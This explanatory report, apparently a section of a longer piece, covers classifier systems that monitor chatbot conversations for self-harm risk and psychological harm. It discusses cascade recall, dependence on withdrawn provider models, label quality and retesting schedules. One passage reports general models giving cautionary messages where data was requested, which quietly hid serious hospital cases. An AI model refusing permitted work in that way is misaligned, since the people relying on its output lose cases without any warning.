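AI companies use small classifiers to monitor conversations with their largest models. One reason is that a chatbot's behaviour can get worse in long conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly involved suicide or self-harm risk, but in 86% of longer test conversations.

On Claude.ai, a small model scans active conversations, and a banner with crisis helplines appears when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the model also flags people seeking help for someone else and fiction with significant themes of suicide. Many people who are not at risk will therefore see the banner, but an unnecessary banner does little harm. Anthropic's account gives test results for Claude's replies but no miss rate for the small model.

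Alerting another person needs more care. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults who want a friend or relative to hear about a serious risk of self-harm. When an automated system detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, which OpenAI aims to have done in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without details of the chat.

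These systems can fail at the classifier. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the decision thresholds. Because the same classifier served everyone, the error could affect any user who wrote in a similar way.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system in which the classifier also changes the chatbot's replies. A lightweight classifier reads each message and all the earlier ones, then labels the message safe, self-harm or harm to others. If a second, reasoning-based check confirms a risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for that kind of risk. The researchers tested this by generating the rest of a conversation from the first confirmed risk onward, with and without the instructions.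 If the classifier flagged nothing, the two versions were identical, so the test can show whether the instructions improve replies but not how many people the classifier missed.

A system can also monitor the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft to detect eight kinds of reply that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging someone to replace human relationships with the chatbot. Large models labelled 47,062 synthetic replies for training. An OpenAI model turned each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a simple linear classifier for each behaviour learned from those numbers. In use, the classifiers flag suspicious replies, and a large model confirms or rejects each flag.

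| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fewer calls to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Large model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Classifiers, then large model | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 73% |

Each score is an average over the eight behaviours, measured on human-labelled replies. The test set was small, about 30% of 644 replies, so the differences in F1 could be due to chance. The reduction in calls is more important, and it reached 97.1% on a sample of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT models, where such behaviour is rare.

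A reply counts only if both stages flag it, so recall falls at each stage. If the classifiers catch 90% of the relevant replies and the large model confirms 85% of those, the system finds 76.5% of all relevant replies. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. Ash's risk classifier also uses a high-recall first stage, followed by a slower model that confirms its flags.

The Microsoft system had trouble with role-play, which the researchers had left out of the training data. In conversations from the companion chatbot Replika, the large model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a physical body, far more than the classifiers did. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions, such as a description of a hug. Akpinar and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers had missed real claims or the large model had taken fiction literally. They also warn that the classifiers'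 probabilities may not be accurate on live conversations.

Another weakness of the design is that the same large models labelled the training data and confirmed the flags, so the confirmation step is unlikely to correct errors that the classifiers learned from those labels. One person checked a selection of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

A classifier that runs alongside a chatbot can be very small. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters performed as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and could run on one device. BERT models did equally well with about a ninth as many parameters as the 1-billion-parameter model.

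### Depending on an outside company's model

A provider can shut down a hosted model soon after a team has built something on it. Kallstenius's group published its study on 8 October 2026. Six days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o-mini would shut down on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions will shut down with it, including the one in the study's average. OpenAI's stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months, but it gave three.

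Retraining a newer model in the same way may not be possible. OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Dates also differ between hosts: Microsoft, which offers fine-tuned GPT-4o through its own platform, lists those deployments for retirement on 31 March 2027.

Embedding models create a less obvious dependence. The Microsoft classifiers are tiny and run anywhere, but they work only with embeddings from one OpenAI model. If OpenAI withdrew that model, the team would have to retrain all eight classifiers on another model's embeddings.

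Withdrawing models also makes published results harder to check. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks in which language models grade replies to people seeking mental-health support. They could not fully reproduce one because its graders, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, were no longer available. Newer models from the same companies gave the same replies lower scores on nearly every measure, especially empathy and active listening. A service that tracked its chatbot's quality with such a grader could see its scores fall suddenly when the grader was replaced, even if the chatbot had not changed.

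Downloadable models can cause similar problems if nobody records the exact version. In a second benchmark, Sprigler and colleagues found that some scores for three open models differed from the original results by more than one point, probably because the versions now available behave differently. They got nearly identical results with the original grader and the same models as before. They recommend saving model versions, prompts and settings along with the data.

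Services that use the same model also tend to make the same errors. Suppose two services each miss 10% of people at risk. If their errors are independent, an at-risk person who contacts both has a 1% chance of being missed by both. If the services use the same model and similar prompts, that chance could be close to 10%. Using models from different companies reduces the problem but may not remove it, since even a word-counting classifier and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini made many of the same errors.

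The provider's policies can also affect results. In the Spanish study, general models occasionally answered highly sensitive notes with a cautionary message instead of the requested data, and the software counted these answers as negative. A hospital could therefore miss some of its most serious cases without seeing an error message.

### Depending on old labels and in-house skills

An institution that keeps a copy of its specialised model can run it indefinitely, and no outside company controls the price. But the model keeps applying the labels it learned, even when language changes, a new group starts using the service or managers redefine "high risk".

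Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, used data from SafeUT, a crisis text service whose counsellors rate each client's risk. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on 120,000 SafeUT conversations and trained a classifier on the ratings of 5,992 conversations from 2020 and 2021, though these ratings may have been unreliable. The classifier missed 38% of the higher-risk conversations and raised false alarms on 7% of the others. A model based on word counts missed 60% of the higher-risk conversations.

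Four reviewers then reread the conversations the classifier had got wrong. Of the 32 it had missed, they judged 15 to be lower risk, as the classifier had. Of the 33 false alarms, they judged 13 to be higher risk according to the paper's table, or about 20 according to its text. Broadbent and colleagues point out that counsellors handle several urgent conversations at once and may make rating mistakes. The counsellors may also have known things about a client that were not in the text. The true miss rate is therefore uncertain, and retraining on more ratings of the same kind would not resolve this uncertainty.

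A hospital that uses a specialised small model needs staff who can collect new labels, retrain the model, reset its thresholds and update its software. If the only person who can do this leaves, the hospital may keep using the old version because it still runs. A prompted general model requires less of this skill because staff can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, but they still need labelled texts to check whether the new prompt is better.

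### What to monitor and when to retest

A service can spot some warning signs without labels by tracking how many texts its model flags, how many it fails to answer, how long the texts are and how often two models disagree. If a model normally flags 30 of 1,000 messages a day, the daily count would usually vary between about 19 and 41 by chance alone. A week at 50 a day would mean that the messages or the model had changed. In the study by Kallstenius's group, the two models disagreed on at least 12% of test posts, so a rise to 20% in use would be a reason to investigate.

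These counts cannot measure missed cases, and reading a few unflagged messages at random will not reveal many. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are severe and the model flags 80 of them, with about 500 false alarms. The 20 it missed are among some 9,400 unflagged messages, so a reviewer who read 300 of those at random would find no severe message about half the time. Reading the unflagged messages that scored closest to the threshold is more efficient, as is collecting severe cases that came to light in other ways, such as through a counsellor or a complaint. Reviewers should still read some random messages, because the model may give a very low score to a kind of risk it does not recognise.

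The service needs two sets of labelled texts for retesting. A fixed set, which nobody uses for training or writing prompts, shows whether a new version is better or worse than the old one. A recent set shows whether the model still works on the texts the service now receives. Both need enough severe cases to measure recall.

The service should retest before it changes the model, prompt, threshold or embedding model, and whenever it adds a language, an age group or a new form for staff. It should also retest on a fixed schedule, for example every three months, because gradual changes have no obvious starting point. Kallstenius's group recommends scheduled recalibration, which means adjusting the model's probabilities to match current cases. After recalibration, the service should also check the weights in an average and the thresholds in a cascade.

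When a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the team should start testing the replacement immediately. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs before switching. Customers can do this only while the old model is available, and three months is short if experts have to label new cases.

Kallstenius's group also calls for a documented way to return to an earlier version. For a downloadable model, this means keeping the old parameters, threshold and software. If a provider shuts down a hosted model, the service may have no earlier version to return to, so it needs another fallback, such as an encoder on its own machines or enough staff to read the messages.
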